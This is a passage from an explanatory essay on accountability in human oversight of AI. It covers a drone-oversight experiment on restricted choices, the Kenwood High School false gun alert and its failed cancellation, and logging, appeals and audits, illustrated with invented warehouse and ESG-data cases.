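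Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues turn the theory into a rule for assigning jobs: nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. A manager who is allowed to reject any hiring recommendation but signs them all without assessing the candidates has authority without real ability. The supervisor was in a similar position with the murky image. An analyst who knows that the model skips footnotes but cannot change how the company uses it has ability without authority.

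### Feeling responsible with fewer choices

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how software that narrows people's choices affects their sense of responsibility. In the experiment, 274 online participants oversaw a simulated delivery drone. They watched ten 40-second videos, each ending in an emergency such as bad weather or a broken propeller. After each video, they had seven seconds to choose an action, such as flying higher or landing at once.

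The screen always showed six actions. One group could select any of them. For the other groups, a simulated AI greyed out the options it classed as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. In the first nine rounds, one action would save the drone, and it was always available. In the tenth, the drone crashed whatever people did. Participants then rated how strongly they agreed that they were responsible for the crash.

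People who could select only one action felt less responsible than people in each of the other groups. They also felt they had contributed less to the crash and understood it less well. Having two, four or six actions did not significantly change how responsible people felt. People with less choice did not shift the blame to the software's developer.

The group with one action also made the most accurate decisions in the first nine rounds, because the only action they could choose was the correct one. Reducing the choice from six actions to two did not significantly improve accuracy. *Give Me a Choice* (2024), a fuller account of the same experiment, reports that people with one action decided faster but felt less autonomous.

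Only one restriction made the drone safer, but it also weakened people's sense of responsibility, which is one reason to have a person there. Faas and colleagues ask whether the law should require human oversight when a design achieves safety by removing the overseer's choices.

The conflict would be different if the software made mistakes. If the AI had left only a wrong action available, the overseer could have rejected it but not saved the drone. Participants could always reject every option, and did so in fewer than 2% of decisions. They were also inexperienced, and nothing real was at stake.

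People can also feel responsible for something without being responsible for it. People with several useless options felt more responsible for the last crash than people with one, even though nobody could have prevented it. An employer could produce the same feeling by giving a supervisor extra buttons that change nothing. Faas and colleagues warn against such "pseudo-choices". When safety requires removing a choice, as with a forklift's automatic brake, the organisation should say so and hold the people who designed, tested and installed the brake responsible for it.

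### The cancelled alert at Kenwood High School

Even a correct override can fail, as happened at Kenwood High School in Maryland on 20 October 2025. Four students were waiting for a lift home after football practice when Omnilert's security software, which analyses footage from the school's cameras, misidentified a bag of Doritos as a gun.

Several people were supposed to check such an alert. Matthews explains in *What is Omnilalert?* (2026) that Omnilert's staff review images of possible weapons before passing them to school security, and school officials decide whether to involve the police. The students' legal complaint alleges that Omnilert's reviewers looked at the image, missed the mistake and forwarded the alert, according to Bot Mutiny's *Omnilert Sued Over AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag* (2026).

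Bureau of AI's *Canceled AI Gun Alert Still Brought Armed Police* recounts that school officials recognised the bag and cancelled the alert within about two minutes. But news reports at the time said the principal had not seen the cancellation and had told the school's police officer, who called for support. The complaint says that at least six police cars arrived and that officers, many with guns drawn, handcuffed and searched the students.

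Maryland's inspector general for education later found that the school had failed to delegate authority properly and that the principal had apparently received no training on the system. In November 2026, the students sued Omnilert, the county, school officials and police officers, but no court has yet tested their allegations.

Better image reviewers might have stopped the alert earlier, but they would not have fixed the cancellation process. Someone also had to make sure a cancellation reached everyone who could act on the original alert. The warehouse has the same weakness if the supervisor clears a breach on the tablet but a copy stays on the worker's record.

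### Keeping people accountable

Each important decision needs a named owner, with a deputy for absences. The supervisor can own the decision to dismiss an alert, but the site manager should own the decision to put a camera in a dark aisle. Owners need enough authority to make the decisions they answer for. If the safety manager asks for better lights and the site manager refuses, the refusal should go on record with the reason, and the site manager should answer for the risk.

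Records make it possible to trace an outcome back to the decisions behind it, which Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues call a backward link. For each alert, the log should contain the image, the software version and settings, the reviewer's decision and reason, and what happened next. Reasons can be short, such as "vest visible behind carton", and some approvals need them too. The employer can delete most images quickly and keep only those from accidents, disputes and audits.

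Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues also argue that people should know, when they make a decision, that they are responsible for its effects. For example, a site manager should know that lighting is their job before an accident happens.

Staff need a way to report incidents, including near misses and overrides that had no effect. The Therac-25 overdoses continued partly because people did not investigate early reports properly, and one operator had learned to ignore the machine's frequent error messages. Reports should go to someone who can order changes and does not run the shift. Employers should not punish workers for honest mistakes they report, or workers will stop reporting.

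Anyone affected by an error needs a way to appeal. A picker should be able to see the image behind a recorded breach, give their account, and get a decision from someone other than the original reviewer. An ESG data provider should accept corrections from workers, unions and investors as well as from rated companies, because those companies may not report errors in their favour.

An independent auditor should choose which cases to inspect, instead of accepting examples from management, and should report to the board and workers' representatives. Cooper and colleagues caution that audits and other professional standards do not guarantee accountability by themselves, so somebody must also be able to demand action on the findings.

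### From the supplier to the board

With these records, an investigator can work out who should answer for what in the forklift accident. The details below are invented.

| Who | What the records show | What they should answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Its tests found that people struggle with images from dark aisles, but the manual gives this one line | Whether customers could have understood the problem |
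| Site manager | Refused a request for better lights | The conditions in which the supervisor had to work |
| Supervisor | Dismissed the alert after four seconds | Whether that was reasonable with this image and workload |
| Safety manager | Had checked no dismissed alerts for three months | Failing to look for a pattern |
| Board | Received figures on how fast staff closed alerts, and never asked how many decisions were right | What it asked managers to achieve, and the money it gave them |

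If the log shows that every supervisor dismissed genuine alerts from that aisle after dark, disciplining this supervisor will not prevent the next accident. If only this supervisor did so, and never opened the images, they bear much more of the blame, though the site manager still has to explain the lighting.

In the ESG example, the analyst approved an incorrect figure of zero deaths, although a footnote on page 112 of the report mentioned a contractor's death. The model had cited page 40. To investigate the error, the data provider needs an auditable chain from the source data to the decision and its effects, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) calls "decision–action lineage".

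| Who | What the records show | What they should answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Model supplier | Told customers that the model may overlook details in long documents | Whether that warning was accurate and clear |
| Head of data | Let the model fill in deaths after testing it only on reports without footnotes | The choice of test |
| Analyst | Checked page 40, as the procedure required | Whether they followed the procedure |
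| Data provider's board | Cut the budget for second checks | The cut, and any warnings it ignored |
| Rating provider | Bought the figure and raised the company's safety score | Its own rating, including its choice of data |

The record should also list the passages the model received. If page 112 was not among them, the search step failed, and a better-trained analyst checking only page 40 would have made the same mistake. The head of data can then look for other companies with zero deaths whose footnotes the model never received.

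If the contractor's union reports the error, the data provider corrects the figure and tells every customer who received it, and the rating provider recalculates the score. To notify those customers, the data provider needs a record of who received which version. Without one, it can correct its own database, but the false zero may remain in its customers' ratings.
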